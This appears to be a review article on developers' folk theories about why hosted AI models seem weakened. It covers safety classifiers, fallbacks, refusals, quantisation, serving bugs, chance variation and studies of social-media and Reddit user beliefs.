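# Developers' folk theories about AI model restrictions and their effects on safety

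## What a user can and cannot see when a model changes

A large language model is a program that writes text piece by piece, using billions of numerical parameters (its weights) that a company has set by training the program on a very large body of text. Most people use hosted models, which run on the computers of a provider such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google and receive requests and return answers over the internet. The user sees the request, the answer and any notice the provider attaches, but cannot see the weights, the provider's own instructions to the model, the safety filters or the condition of the servers. Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou (2026) point out in *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* that new models, new features, safety updates and changed rate limits all alter what users experience, even when the product keeps its name.

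When a hosted model refuses a harmless request, or does badly at something it used to do well, its users have to work out the reason for themselves. Researchers call the result a folk theory: an informal explanation, based on experience and hearsay, of how a system they cannot inspect works. The term came to computing from anthropology and cognitive science, largely through studies of social media feeds, and is still loosely defined. *The Algorithm and the User* (DeVito, Hancock and colleagues, 2018) collected four definitions, which agree that the knowledge is informal but differ on points such as whether a folk theory has to name causes. One of the four limits folk theories to non-professionals, which would exclude programmers. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) has a more useful definition, in which "folk" describes the kind of explanation, whatever the expertise of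 the person giving it. Under that definition, a programmer who knows in detail how a model generates text can still hold a folk theory, such as a hunch that the model gets worse on Friday afternoons.

"Developers" here means people who build software with or on these models, from a programmer using a coding assistant to a firm whose product sends requests through an API (the channel by which one program calls another). "Providers" are the companies that host the models. There is some reason to consider developers separately from other users. Rapp, Di Lodovico and Di Caro found in *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) that people with a computing background, or long practice with these models, treated a nonsensical answer as an error and carried on, while novices saw it as the model's own act and found it uncanny. People who see an error may well look for whoever introduced it.

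Research on folk theories has mostly not examined whether they are true. According to *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (2026), researchers who collect these theories care more about what they imply about users' perceptions than about their accuracy. DeVito (2021), in *Adaptive Folk Theorization as a Path to Algorithmic Literacy on Changing Platforms*, noted that users of social platforms must keep revising their theories because the platforms keep changing. A developer's correct belief about a hosted model can likewise become wrong within a couple of months as the model changes.

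The third question matters for safety. A developer who blames safety measures for bad answers might try a jailbreak, an input meant to make a model answer what those measures would block. Another might switch to an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Some open-weight models are uncensored, meaning that someone has altered and republished them so that they refuse little or nothing, and a developer might choose one of these. A developer might also keep using the same model but stop believing what providers say about safety.

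### "Nerfed", "lobotomised" and "throttled"

Users have a few words for a model they believe someone has deliberately weakened. "Nerfed" comes from video games, where it describes a weapon that the designers have made less powerful. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) reports that users applied the word to Claude models in April 2026, suspecting that Anthropic had scaled them back to save money or to free computing capacity for a stronger model, Mythos. Anthropic replied that it had changed a default setting, but denied both motives. "Lobotomised" suggests blandness as much as lost ability. In 404 Media's *‘Lobotomized’: Character.AI Is Showing What AI Enshittification Looks Like*, a user of the companion app Character.AI, not a developer, applied it to a new model that felt generic. The company had replaced several older models and added filters. "Throttled" comes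 from internet service, where a carrier slows down a customer's connection, and implies that the provider is rationing computing power.

Each of these words combines an observation with an accusation. In *Anti Gravity Performance Decline* (2026), a thread on Google's developer forum, one user complained that the coding tool Antigravity had stopped following instructions, and another replied, "Yeah they nerfed it." Anyone who writes that is claiming that quality fell, that a change by the provider caused the fall, and that the provider intended it. The first claim can be true even if the other two are false. A regression is a measurable fall in a product's quality after a change, intended or not. A restriction is anything a provider does that limits what a model will answer or how well it answers, for safety, cost or commercial reasons. A bug can cause a regression without any restriction.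 It is also possible that quality did not fall at all. Axios also mentions habituation, in which users grow used to what once impressed them and begin to notice the flaws. The Decoder traces the pattern of complaint and denial back to ChatGPT in late 2023.

### The layers between a request and an answer

Every answer uses computing time, so providers limit how much a subscriber can use in a given period. A user who reaches the limit typically sees a message and has to wait, pay more or switch to a smaller model. The limit does not make individual answers worse. Users can mistake a fault for a tighter limit. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, a caching bug in Claude Code, the company's coding assistant, probably used up some users' allowances too fast in spring 2026.

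Next, the provider adds its own text, called a system prompt, before the user's request. This prompt sets tone, length and tool use, among other things, and the provider can rewrite it without retraining the model. Anthropic publishes system prompts for its Claude models, but in most products users see only the prompt's effects, such as shorter answers.

A safety classifier is a separate model that checks requests or answers and can block or redirect them. Providers use classifiers to keep dangerous abilities from people who would misuse them, but classifiers sometimes treat harmless requests as harmful (false positives) or let harmful ones through (false negatives). Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company deliberately launched its Claude Fable 5 model with almost all biology queries blocked. It knew that many legitimate users would suffer, but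 the alternative was to delay the release by weeks or months. Complaints of overblocking at launch were therefore correct. A retrained classifier later cut biology interventions by about 85% in Anthropic's testing.

What users see when a classifier flags a request varies a good deal. OpenAI's customers may receive an error with the code "cyber_policy", and OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* warns that a whole organisation can temporarily lose access after repeated flags if it has not given its end users separate identifiers. In other cases, OpenAI tells the user that the request needs additional safety checks and offers a faster model that may be less capable. The trigger can also be hard to find. Anthropic's classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so text the user never typed can trigger one, as Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation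 with Fable 5* warns.

In a fallback, the provider hands a request to a different, usually weaker, model than the one the user chose. This lets the provider withhold a dangerous ability and still give some answer. In Anthropic's apps, the user sees a notice, and a label on the answer names the model that wrote it. The conversation then stays on that model until the user switches back. In *Codex CLI Cyber Safety*, Vaughan (2026) describes a similar system for suspected cyberattacks in OpenAI's coding assistant Codex. Anthropic blocks some requests outright, including attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning, according to its article *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*. In Anthropic's API, fallback is off until the developer configures it, and *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) shows how to do so in code.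 The developer's own customers then learn of a switch only if the developer tells them.

A provider can also restrict a request without telling the user, which is called a hidden safeguard. Fortune (2026) reported that Fable 5 launched with one for some AI development work, and that the provider disclosed it in the model's system card. A system card is the document in which a company describes a model's tests, risks and safeguards at release.

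A refusal is any answer in which the model or a filter declines the request. A trained refusal comes from the model itself, which learned from training examples in which the right response to a harmful request was to decline. OpenAI's *GPT-5-Codex system card* says that safeguards should prevent malware without impeding legitimate work that uses similar techniques, such as low-level kernel engineering. The user sees a trained refusal as ordinary prose, with nothing to mark it as the product of a safety measure.

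Reasoning effort is a setting for how long a model works on a problem before it answers. More effort generally gives better answers, but it is slower and uses up a user's allowance sooner, so providers choose a default in between and sometimes change it. The setting is often visible, but many users don't look at it. When Anthropic lowered the default in Claude Code and added notices about it, most users stayed on the lower setting.

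Two further layers, numerical compression and serving faults, are harder to see. In numerical compression, or quantisation, the provider stores the model's weights with fewer digits to save memory and money. A model with 100 billion parameters takes up about 200 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter and 50 gigabytes at 4 bits. The rounding can reduce accuracy, but users can't tell from an answer that it has happened. Serving faults are unintended errors in the systems that run the model. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) describes three that overlapped in August and September 2025. One sent requests to the wrong servers and, in its worst hour, affected 16% of requests to one model, Sonnet 4. Some users sometimes saw odd or poor answers before Anthropic opened a public incident report, *Model output quality* (2025).

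### Error, canned and generated refusals

An open refusal gives some evidence of which layer produced it. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (Noels, Bied and colleagues, 2025) audited 14 models by asking each to describe 2,371 political figures in up to six languages. Of the 156,486 responses, 3.3% were refusals, which the researchers sorted into three types. In an error refusal, the application returns a moderation error and no answer. A canned refusal is a preset message, which the researchers recognised because the same words came back for clearly different questions. The remaining refusals were generated, with new wording each time, and the researchers needed a second language model to read the responses and identify them.

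Error and canned refusals suggest a guardrail outside the model, such as a safety classifier. Generated refusals suggest the model's own training. Because a model's word choice is partly random, the same question may get a generated refusal on one try and an answer on the next. Among the models in the audit, only DeepSeek and Gemini returned errors, and Gemini returned them far more often with its default safety filters on. The type of refusal does not prove where it came from, however. Noels and colleagues stress that they often could not establish intent, and some generated refusals merely stated that the model did not know the person.

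Newer interfaces have also made the types of restriction harder to tell apart. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, when a classifier on a recent Claude model declines a request, the developer's program receives a normal response, not an error. The response has a stop reason of "refusal" and a category naming the policy area. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* reserves error codes for requests that fail input or copyright checks. A developer who searches the logs only for errors will miss the classifier's refusals, and may mistake a reply the classifier cut off partway for a poor answer from the model.

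If a model's answers get weaker with no notice to the user, the change is even harder to detect because there is no refusal. Noels and colleagues looked for omissions by comparing models. If at least 80% of the models mentioned something, such as a crime that a politician was accused of, and one model left it out, they counted that as "soft censorship". The method needs many models and a question that most of them answer the same way, so it doesn't work for a developer who has only one assistant and one task.

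### A worse answer on a familiar task

Suppose a developer asks a coding assistant for a function that reads a website's login records and counts the failed attempts for each day. Last week it produced a working function with tests, but this week it produces ten lines that miscount the attempts around midnight. Any of the layers could have caused the difference, or it could be due to chance.

| Possible cause | How it could produce this answer | What would help to show it |
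|---|---|---|
| Usage limit | The developer, near the cap, has moved to a smaller model | Account page; model name in the logs |
| System prompt | A new instruction demands brevity | The same request through the API, without the product's prompt |
| Safety classifier | A file of attack samples in the project triggers a block midway | Stop reason or error code in the logs |
| Fallback | A weaker model has been answering since an earlier flag | Notice in the conversation; model name in the logs |
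| Trained refusal | The model avoids the part that resembles an attack | Repeated runs with the request reworded |
| Reasoning effort | A lower default leaves less work before the answer | The same request with the effort set by hand |
| Numerical compression | Rounding tips the model into a wrong step | Repeated runs against an uncompressed copy, where one exists |
| Serving fault | The request reaches a badly configured server | Repeated runs at different hours; the provider's incident page |
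| Chance | Nothing has changed | Repeated runs |

The easiest way for a user to check for a model change is to read the logs. In *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026), a thread on the programmers' forum Hacker News, a developer who felt a sudden change switched on Codex's logs and found the name of an older model in them. The logs showed which model had answered, but not why. Logs of this kind don't show compression, and a hidden safeguard may not appear in them either.

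A second check is to call a frozen model, meaning a dated or downloadable version whose weights no longer change. If the dated version still does the task well through the API, the problem is more likely in the coding product (its prompt, its default effort or its handling of the conversation). If the dated version fails too, the cause could still be the classifiers, the servers or chance, because the date fixes only the weights. An undated name doesn't guarantee even the same weights. OpenAI warns customers of its cybersecurity models that the model behind an undated name can change and depends on the access OpenAI has approved for them.

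People usually underestimate the role of chance. If a model solves a task four times in five, a developer who succeeded last week has a one-in-five chance of failing this week even if nothing has changed. If 1,000 developers try such a task once in each of the two weeks, about 160 will succeed and then fail. About 160 others will see the reverse, but they have less reason to start a thread about it.

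Repeated runs can separate chance from a real decline, but it takes more runs than most people would guess. If the success rate was 80% in twenty runs last week and is 60% in twenty runs today, the standard error of the difference is √(0.8 × 0.2/20 + 0.6 × 0.4/20), or about 0.14. The gap of 0.20 is then only 1.4 standard errors and could easily be chance. With 100 runs on each side, the same gap exceeds three standard errors. A fall from 80% to 77% would need roughly 1,500 runs on each side to reach two standard errors.

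To check whether a model has changed, a developer needs to compare many answers to the same task from before and after the suspected change. Few developers store a hundred answers to a task that is going well, and they cannot collect them after the provider has changed something. Developers who run an open-weight model on their own machine can collect them later by using the same software and settings. Those who use a hosted model usually have only one good answer, one bad one, and other people's stories to compare.

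## Interviews about how people explain algorithms and chatbots

Social media users had much the same problem before hosted language models existed. A news feed shows which posts a ranking algorithm selected but not how it selected them, so a user who wonders why a friend's post never appeared has only the feed and other people's guesses to go on. Researchers began interviewing such users in the mid-2010s and have since asked chatbot users similar questions.

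The idea of a folk theory of a machine is older than today's algorithms and chatbots. Quartz's *Facebook’s news feed algorithm is so mysterious, users are developing “folk theories” about how it works* mentions a 1986 study of what people believed about their thermostats. Some held a "feedback theory", in which the thermostat switches the heating on and off to keep a set temperature. Others held a "valve theory", in which turning the dial up brings heat faster, like opening a tap further. The valve theory is wrong for an ordinary thermostat, but someone who turns the dial far up on a cold evening does end up in a warm room, and so has little reason to give it up.

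### News feeds and timelines

Eslami, Rickman and colleagues (2015), in *I always assumed that I wasn’t really that close to [her]*, interviewed 40 Facebook users in and around Champaign, Illinois. They built a tool, FeedVis, that showed each person's feed beside everything their friends had posted. Twenty-five of the 40 had not known that Facebook filtered the feed. These users blamed missing posts on their own fast scrolling or on their friends. One woman had never seen a certain friend's posts and had concluded that the two of them weren't close, but Facebook had probably filtered the posts out.

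Most of the 15 participants who already knew about the filter had worked it out for themselves. Twelve had noticed that some friends appeared far more often than others, and seven had reasoned that Facebook held too much material to show it all. One participant, who felt they saw only 30 of their roughly 900 friends, said "there's something going on, I just don't know what it is exactly." More active users were more likely to know about the filter, but years of membership made no noticeable difference. All seven participants who managed a Facebook page or group, and could therefore see how many people each post had reached, knew that a filter existed.

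Nineteen of the 40 participants were dissatisfied or angry when FeedVis showed them the missing posts, but by the end of the session more than half had come to appreciate the filter because much of what it removed didn't interest them. Of the 30 who answered a follow-up two to six months later, 24 were at least as satisfied with the feed as before. The woman who had misjudged her friend had stopped using Facebook and wrote that she felt "like I was being lied to".

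A later paper, *First I “like” it, then I hide it* (Eslami, Karahalios and colleagues, 2016), reported ten folk theories from interviews with 40 Facebook users. In some, the feed favoured people or content that the user had engaged with. In others, Facebook tried to balance different types of friends or content, and in one the selection was random, according to DeVito, Gergle and Birnholtz's summary in *Algorithms ruin everything* (2017).

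In *The algorithmic imaginary*, Bucher (2016) studied when people notice algorithms. She searched Twitter over nine months for remarks about Facebook's algorithm, wrote to 47 of the people who had made them, and conducted email interviews with the 25 who agreed. She uses the term "algorithmic imaginary" for how people think about what algorithms are, what they should be and how they work, and for what those ideas lead people to do. Participants generally noticed the algorithm when it seemed to break down. A 25-year-old quality assurance engineer had tweeted that he was "pretty sure the Facebook algorithm is getting worse" after the same five or six stories stayed at the top of his feed for hours. Developers now make very similar complaints about hosted models. Because Bucher found her participants through tweets like his, her interviews can't be used to estimate how many users were content.

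People can also form a theory about an algorithm they have never encountered. In February 2016 BuzzFeed News reported that Twitter was about to replace its chronological timeline with one ordered by an algorithm. DeVito and colleagues, who describe the report as false, collected 102,827 English-language tweets with the hashtag #RIPTwitter over five days. They sorted 10,050 by hand and trained a classifier to sort the rest. Of the hand-sorted tweets, 68% were negative and fewer than 1% were positive.

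Only 23% of the hand-sorted tweets contained any theory of what the algorithm would do. About a third of these theories were that it would affect the timeline in some unspecified way, and nearly another third defined it only as the opposite of a chronological timeline. Another 5% predicted a copy of another platform. The rest named a selection criterion: popularity (12%), Twitter's own priorities (11%) or relevance to the user (8%). The classifier identified about 5,800 of the 102,827 tweets as naming such a criterion. A very large number of complaints about an algorithm can therefore contain few ideas about how it works, and in this case none of those ideas came from using it.

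### Shadowbanning

The closest precedent for "nerfed" is probably "shadowbanned". According to *Shadowbanning Is Big Tech's Big Problem*, the word first described moderators hiding a troll's posts from everyone except the troll. During the 2010s, people began to use it whenever a platform removed or demoted posts without telling the person who wrote them. Users whose audience shrinks often can't tell whether they have been shadowbanned or are just unpopular.

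Platforms do demote posts in this way. *Do Not Recommend* (Gillespie, 2022) describes how many of them quietly identify content they consider not quite bad enough to remove, and limit how far it circulates. Platforms have also denied shadowbanning. Such a denial and a user's complaint can both be true if the company uses the word in its older sense and the user means any demotion. Kelley Cotter, a communication scholar who studied Instagram influencers, coined the term "black box gaslighting" for cases in which a platform uses its authority over its own algorithm to make users doubt what they have observed. Anthropic's reply to the complaints of April 2026 allowed a similar argument, since it confirmed a changed default but denied the suspected motives.

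For *Censored, Suspended, Shadowbanned*, West (2018) surveyed 519 people who had experienced content moderation about how they thought it worked and what they had done about it. She found that its effects on them went far beyond freedom of expression, and that their theories shaped how they felt about the platform. All her respondents had experienced moderation, which may not be true of everyone who suspects a shadowban.

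The University of Michigan's *Shadowbanning some marginalized social media users believe their content is suppressed* (2024) describes a survey and interview study of people of different races, genders and sexual orientations, who tested one another's suspicions of being shadowbanned and reported back. The researchers call this "collaborative algorithm investigation". Many of those who believed that a platform had shadowbanned them were frustrated and thought less of the platform. Such tests can be quite informative on a social platform, because a second user can look for the missing post, but they are less informative with a language model, because two developers can get different answers to the same request by chance.

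### Theories about chatbots

In *Into the black box*, Li, Kim and Lou (2026) analysed focus groups in which laypeople discussed chatbots such as ChatGPT. Participants had theories about where a chatbot gets its knowledge, how it works, what characteristics it has, and what users can expect of it. They had built these theories by interpreting terms such as "machine learning", drawing conclusions from their own use of chatbots, and comparing chatbots with familiar objects. Technical terms can help people understand chatbots, but they can also mislead. Someone who hears "machine learning" might reasonably suppose that a chatbot learns from each conversation, and then explain a bad answer by what other users have taught it.

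For *Users' Mental Models of Generative AI Chatbot Ecosystems*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) interviewed 21 people in the United States for about an hour each. Each participant went through most of a hotel booking twice, once with Google's Gemini, which used Google's own hotel service, and once with ChatGPT, which used Expedia's. They then drew a diagram of where they thought their information had gone. The researchers found four mental models for Gemini.

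| Mental model | What participants believed about Gemini | Participants | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key player | Gemini handles the booking itself and exchanges data with Google | 4 | Trust in Google does not extend to Gemini |
| Medium | Gemini passes information to Google, which arranges the booking | 4 | Trust in Google extends to Gemini, though the two are separate |
| Representation | Gemini and Google are the same thing | 4 | Trust in one is trust in the other |
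| Agent | Gemini deals directly with the hotel service | 9 | Google as a company does not come into it |

All 21 participants held the agent model for ChatGPT. This model leaves out OpenAI, whose computers receive everything a user types into ChatGPT. Participants also trusted this arrangement more and had fewer concerns about it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the companies' reputations influenced the models, and Google was the one participants talked about at length. The interview questions concerned data and privacy, so we cannot infer from the four models how the same people would explain a refusal or a poor answer.

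### How a theory forms

Together, these studies suggest a sequence of steps, though none followed one person through all of them. The developer whose coding assistant wrote a good function for counting failed logins last week and a bad one this week could go through every step in an afternoon.

A folk theory begins with a surprise. Bucher's participants noticed the algorithm when its results disappointed them, and the #RIPTwitter complaints were mostly about a threat to the way Twitter had always worked. Similarly, a developer may have had weeks of good answers from a model without wondering what produced them.

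The developer then compares today's function with last week's, asks a colleague, and perhaps searches a forum and finds others who think the model has got worse. Most of the Facebook users who discovered the filter unaided likewise did so by comparing how often different friends appeared. DeVito describes folk theories as socially constructed, and by this point much of the developer's theory may have come from other people.

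People explain how a system works by analogy with something they already know. The people who managed Facebook pages applied what they had learned from page statistics to their personal feeds, and they were right. Chatbot users often have less to draw on. CNTI's *Where Information Comes From*, a study by a research centre on news and technology, found that interviewees in the United States and India had no clear vocabulary for how a chatbot produces language, so they used words for human activities, such as "thinking". Developers know more suitable analogies, but the most natural one, ordinary software, can mislead them. Most software gives the same output for the same input, so when a program starts to behave differently, somebody has usually changed something, whereas a language model may behave differently only by chance.

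Next, people look for someone to blame and for a motive. Facebook users who didn't know that their feed was filtered blamed their friends or themselves, while those who knew could blame Facebook. A musician in Bucher's study suspected that Facebook would show only posts that people had paid to promote. One of Wang and colleagues' participants explained Google's use of her data with the saying that if you're not paying, you're the product. People seem to base these motives on what they already thought about the company, since neither a feed nor a chatbot's answer reveals one. A developer who knows that computing time is expensive might first explain a restriction as cost-cutting, while one who recently ran into a refusal might explain it as a safety measure.

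Finally, people test the theory, often with tests it can hardly fail. Most of Bucher's participants had experimented with Facebook's algorithm. The musician believed that a post without reactions in its first ten minutes or so would sink down the feed, and a Canadian student believed much the same about the first five minutes. Both had seen it happen. But a dull post would get few likes early and few later under almost any algorithm, so they could not tell from experience whether their theory or another was correct.

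Developers usually test an explanation by changing something and trying again. Suppose the model succeeds at a task four times in five. If a failure was due to chance, any remedy will then appear to work four times in five, whether it is a new session, a politer request or a jailbreak. A developer who blamed the safety filters and reworded the request to get past them would have what looks like proof that the filters were the cause. Repeating the original request several times would expose the mistake, but people have little reason to resend a request that has just failed.

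### Asking the model to explain itself

Chatbot users can ask the system what happened, which Facebook users could not do. Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, argues that the reply is not really an explanation. When a user asks why a model gave an answer, the model runs again and predicts suitable text word by word, as it did the first time. A true account of the mechanism would have to draw on the training data, the parameters or the activations (the numbers the network computes on its way to an answer). If the model cannot consult these when it writes the explanation, the explanation cannot reflect them.

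Sarkar calls such replies "exoplanations" because they are outside the process they appear to describe. One of his examples is the New York lawyers who submitted a legal brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. They had tried to check one case by asking ChatGPT whether it was real, and ChatGPT said it was.

The claim that a model can never report accurately on its own workings is a strong one, and the evidence Sarkar himself cites is mixed. In one study, models' explanations of which parts of an input had mattered did about as well as a standard analytical method, but in several others models misdescribed the reasons for their answers. Developers' suspicions usually concern the simpler question of what the provider has done. A model has no access to the provider's servers, so unless the provider puts the information in the prompt, it has no basis for reporting whether a default setting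 has changed, whether a different model wrote the previous answer, or whether the provider has compressed its weights. If a developer asks whether it has become weaker, it will still produce a fluent reply, and a leading question may well produce the answer it suggests.

People tend to find such replies persuasive. In-Mind's *How humans form beliefs about conversational AI* describes an experiment in which participants estimated quantities using advice that ChatGPT had written beforehand. They gave the advice more weight when it came with a verbal explanation, but less when the explanation suggested that the advice was poor. A model's "admission" that its provider has restricted it could similarly persuade a developer, and then others who see a screenshot of it.

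### Models presented as companions

What people hear about language models can also affect their theories. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute to Them*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 470 adults in the United States to four groups. Three groups each watched a different video, under five minutes long, that presented the models as machines, tools or companions. The fourth watched nothing. Everyone then rated, on a seven-point scale, how much language models have each of 40 mental capacities, such as having intentions or remembering things. The companion group rated them 2.76 on average, compared with 2.40 for the other groups. The gap was about half a point for emotional and cognitive capacities and close to zero for physiological ones.

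A second experiment nine months later, with 604 new participants, found the same effect. It also tested whether the videos changed how people used a model's answers to difficult factual questions. Overall, participants chose the same answer as the model about 75% of the time, whichever video they had seen. But the machine video made people more careful with answers that contradicted themselves. Participants who had watched it agreed with 57% of those answers, compared with 62% across all groups.

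Someone who credits a model with intentions may also blame a wrong answer on the model being lazy or unwilling. Chen and colleagues did not test for that. In their study, the companion video changed what people believed about models without changing how much they relied on one, which is a reason for caution about inferring behaviour from theories. A developer who believes that safety filters have ruined a model will not necessarily act on that belief.

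### What carries over to developers

Interviews with 25 or 40 people can uncover theories but can't reliably show how common they are. Eslami and colleagues found in 2015 that most of their participants did not know about Facebook's filter. Bucher notes that Rader and Gray surveyed 464 users the same year and found that 75% did not think they saw everything their friends posted, while only 8% thought they did. The two studies used different participants and methods, and neither result can represent all Facebook users.

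Larger surveys can help once researchers know what to ask about. *What's the Folk Theory?* (French and Hancock, 2017) collected metaphors for Facebook's News Feed and for Twitter from 3,375 people, then used surveys of 1,547 and 1,597 people to group the metaphors into underlying theories. *How do people think AI works?* (Mishra, 2026) reports a survey of 2,301 American adults from August 2025. When asked what AI does with a question, 45% said it looks up the exact answer in a database. Only 28% chose the correct description, that it guesses the next words from patterns it has learned.

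Interviews also cannot show whether a theory is true. Eslami and colleagues could check one belief, that the feed showed everything, because their tool FeedVis retrieved the posts that Facebook had left out. An interviewer who talks to users of a hosted model has no comparable tool and can only record a user's belief that the provider has weakened the model.

None of these studies set out to interview developers about the models they build on. Li and colleagues studied laypeople, and Chen and colleagues screened out people with a background in computer science. Five of Wang and colleagues' 21 participants worked in IT or software development. Three of the five held the agent model of Gemini, one the key player model and one the representation model. Five people cannot represent developers in general, but their technical work evidently did not lead them all to the same explanation.

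Developers may well be better than lay users at noticing that a hidden layer exists. They can read logs, call dated versions and repeat a request a hundred times. In the Facebook study, all the participants who worked with statistics knew about the filter. It is less clear whether developers are better at working out which layer caused a particular bad answer. A developer who has heard of classifiers, fallbacks, effort settings and compression has more theories than a novice, but often no more evidence for choosing between them.

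## What forum posts say about models getting worse

Forum posts are dated, and there are hundreds of thousands of them, so they can show whether complaints become more common after a provider changes a model. People also write them without prompting from researchers. But someone who is happy with a model has little reason to post about it.

### Three years of Reddit posts

Rahimzadeh and colleagues carried out the largest study of this kind. They collected posts from 20 Reddit forums about AI products, dated October 2022 to December 2025, and kept 668,063 after discarding deleted and removed ones. About 68% came from two forums, r/ChatGPT and r/OpenAI. The researchers used an open-weight language model to identify the AI models mentioned in each post. If a post mentioned only one, they also used it to label the poster's attitude to that model as positive, neutral or negative.

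As a check, three people labelled 150 posts by hand, and the program matched their majority label on 82%. Most of its errors came from labelling neutral posts as negative or positive. It labelled 51 posts negative and 34 positive, where the human majority found 42 and 26. The overall levels (38% negative, 20% positive, 42% neutral) are therefore less reliable than the changes over time, provided the program made the same mistakes throughout.

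The program also sorted posts by topic. It summarised them in 365 batches, proposed recurring "concepts" for each batch and merged the duplicates, which left 236 concepts. Each concept came with a question for deciding whether a post belonged to it. A post belongs to "Performance Decline Perception" if it mentions users noticing a drop in the quality, speed or reliability of answers, whatever the poster thinks caused it. "Perceived Limitations & Censorship" covers reduced capabilities, over-filtering and censorship together, so it can't separate users who think a model has become weaker from users who think it has become stricter. The program checked each post only against the concepts from the post's own batch, so it probably missed many matches with concepts from other batches.

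Between late 2022 and late 2025, the share of negative posts about OpenAI's models rose from 27% to 46%, while the share of neutral posts fell by nearly as much. The negative share for Google's models rose by about 15 percentage points from March 2023. For Anthropic's models, negative posts fell from 49% to 27% between late 2023 and late 2025, and positive posts rose from 20% to 35%. Favorable posts in forums devoted to Claude don't explain this improvement, since 36.7% of posts about Anthropic's models were negative there, compared with 28.7% elsewhere.

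A rise in complaints does not show that the models got worse. Users' standards may have risen, as *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) found among people judging unchanged models, and the people posting in 2025 were not all the same as those posting in 2022. But Anthropic's figures are evidence against the idea that users inevitably view a provider's models less favorably over time.

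### Before and after a release

Rahimzadeh and colleagues also compared posts from equal periods before and after each of 35 model releases. The periods were 46 days for OpenAI, 55 for Anthropic, 104 for Google and 25 for DeepSeek. The table gives the percentage-point changes for six releases.

| Release | Positive posts | Negative posts | Concept that rose most |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | −8.1 | +16.0 | Feature Expectation Gap (+14.9) |
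| Gemini 2.5 (March 2025) | +3.7 | +0.1 | Performance Decline Perception (+5.6) |
| Claude 4 (May 2025) | +5.3 | −10.5 | Integration & Automation (+6.2) |
| Claude 4.1 (August 2025) | −0.5 | +6.4 | Performance Decline Perception (+6.8) |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | −3.5 | +10.3 | Performance Decline Perception (+9.3) |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | +3.1 | −4.3 | Technical Frustrations (+4.5) |

GPT-5 had the worst reception of any OpenAI release apart from GPT-3.5, for which the researchers had only 47 earlier posts. According to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*, complaints filled r/ChatGPT almost immediately, and OpenAI apologised and partly backed down. Some users reported broken writing and coding workflows, and others the loss of a companion. They were right that something had changed, but they were comparing GPT-5 with GPT-4o, the model OpenAI had openly replaced, whereas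 a developer who thinks a model has been "nerfed" believes the same model has got worse.

After GPT-5.1, posts under "Perceived Limitations & Censorship" fell by 10.6 points. The researchers attribute this to the GPT-5 backlash dying down. Another explanation is that the "before" figure was unusually high, since that period began at about the time OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT was rerouting sensitive conversations to other models. But complaints specifically about moderation and refusals rose by 3.5 points, so annoyance with restrictions had not gone away.

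The posts about Claude are probably the closest to developers' concerns. In the researchers' samples from around the release of Claude 4, 13 of 100 earlier posts and 64 of 100 later ones mentioned Claude Code. Claude 4.1 was the only Anthropic release followed by a clear turn for the worse, which the researchers trace to two events. One was a fault in Opus 4.1 from 28 to 31 August 2025, which Anthropic acknowledged. The other was the weekly usage limits that Anthropic announced about two weeks before the release and introduced about three weeks after it. Before the release, people complained about the limits as a pricing issue. Once the limits began to interrupt people's tasks, the program classified many of the complaints as "Inconsistent Behavior Frustration", so a usage limit can look like a fall in quality in these data.

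One post from around the release of Claude 4.1, which the researchers paraphrase, advised users to take screenshots as proof for when Anthropic quietly made the model worse in a few weeks. There was no sign of a decline yet. A real fault followed within the month, which must have looked like confirmation, although the poster had predicted a quiet downgrade rather than a fault that the company would acknowledge and repair. After Anthropic closed the incident, another user insisted that answers were still poor and found the company's denial more worrying than the bug. It would have been hard to persuade either user that a later bad answer was due to chance.

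The main problem with DeepSeek-R1, a free and very capable Chinese model, was demand. Posts about DeepSeek's models jumped from 119 in the 25 days before the release to 2,253 in the 25 days after, and many of the new users met errors and outages. Users also complained of censorship because the model refused or deleted answers on politically sensitive subjects, but this was not among the five concepts that rose most. These complaints concern political control, not filters against cyberattacks, even if users call both "censorship". Discussion of running the model on one's own hardware, and of privacy, rose by 7.5 points, in a tone the researchers describe as neutral. These developers may have come for the open weights rather than to escape a restriction.

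Some complaints are specific enough to test. After Google replaced the version of Gemini 2.5 Pro behind its product on 6 May 2025, users named the new version and wrote that it was worse at everything except coding. Others are about missing features rather than decline. The largest rise of any concept in the study, 19.4 points after GPT-4o's release in May 2024, came mainly from users asking for the voice and video features that OpenAI had demonstrated but not yet released.

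### The #Keep4o protest

When OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, users on X protested under the hashtag #Keep4o, and the company restored the model within days. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analyzes 1,482 English-language posts from 6 to 14 August. Two researchers read and coded every post. About 13% expressed practical dependence on the model, such as a creative business built around it, and about 27% expressed attachment to it as a companion. Some posts expressed both, and well over half fitted none of the codes.

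Users knew that GPT-5 had replaced GPT-4o, so they didn't need a folk theory to explain the change, but their protest is evidence about why a change makes people angry. Users' rights came up in 27.7% of posts that mentioned a loss of choice and 14.9% of other posts, while grief and betrayal were not clearly more common in the first group. Among the 31 posts with the most coercive language, such as "forced", 51.6% mentioned rights. Lai treats these as associations, and 31 posts is a very small sample. The measures are also somewhat circular, because a person who complains of losing a choice is already close to claiming a right to choose. Still, some of these users would have objected to the switch even if GPT-5 had been better, including one who wrote, "I don't care if your new model is smarter."

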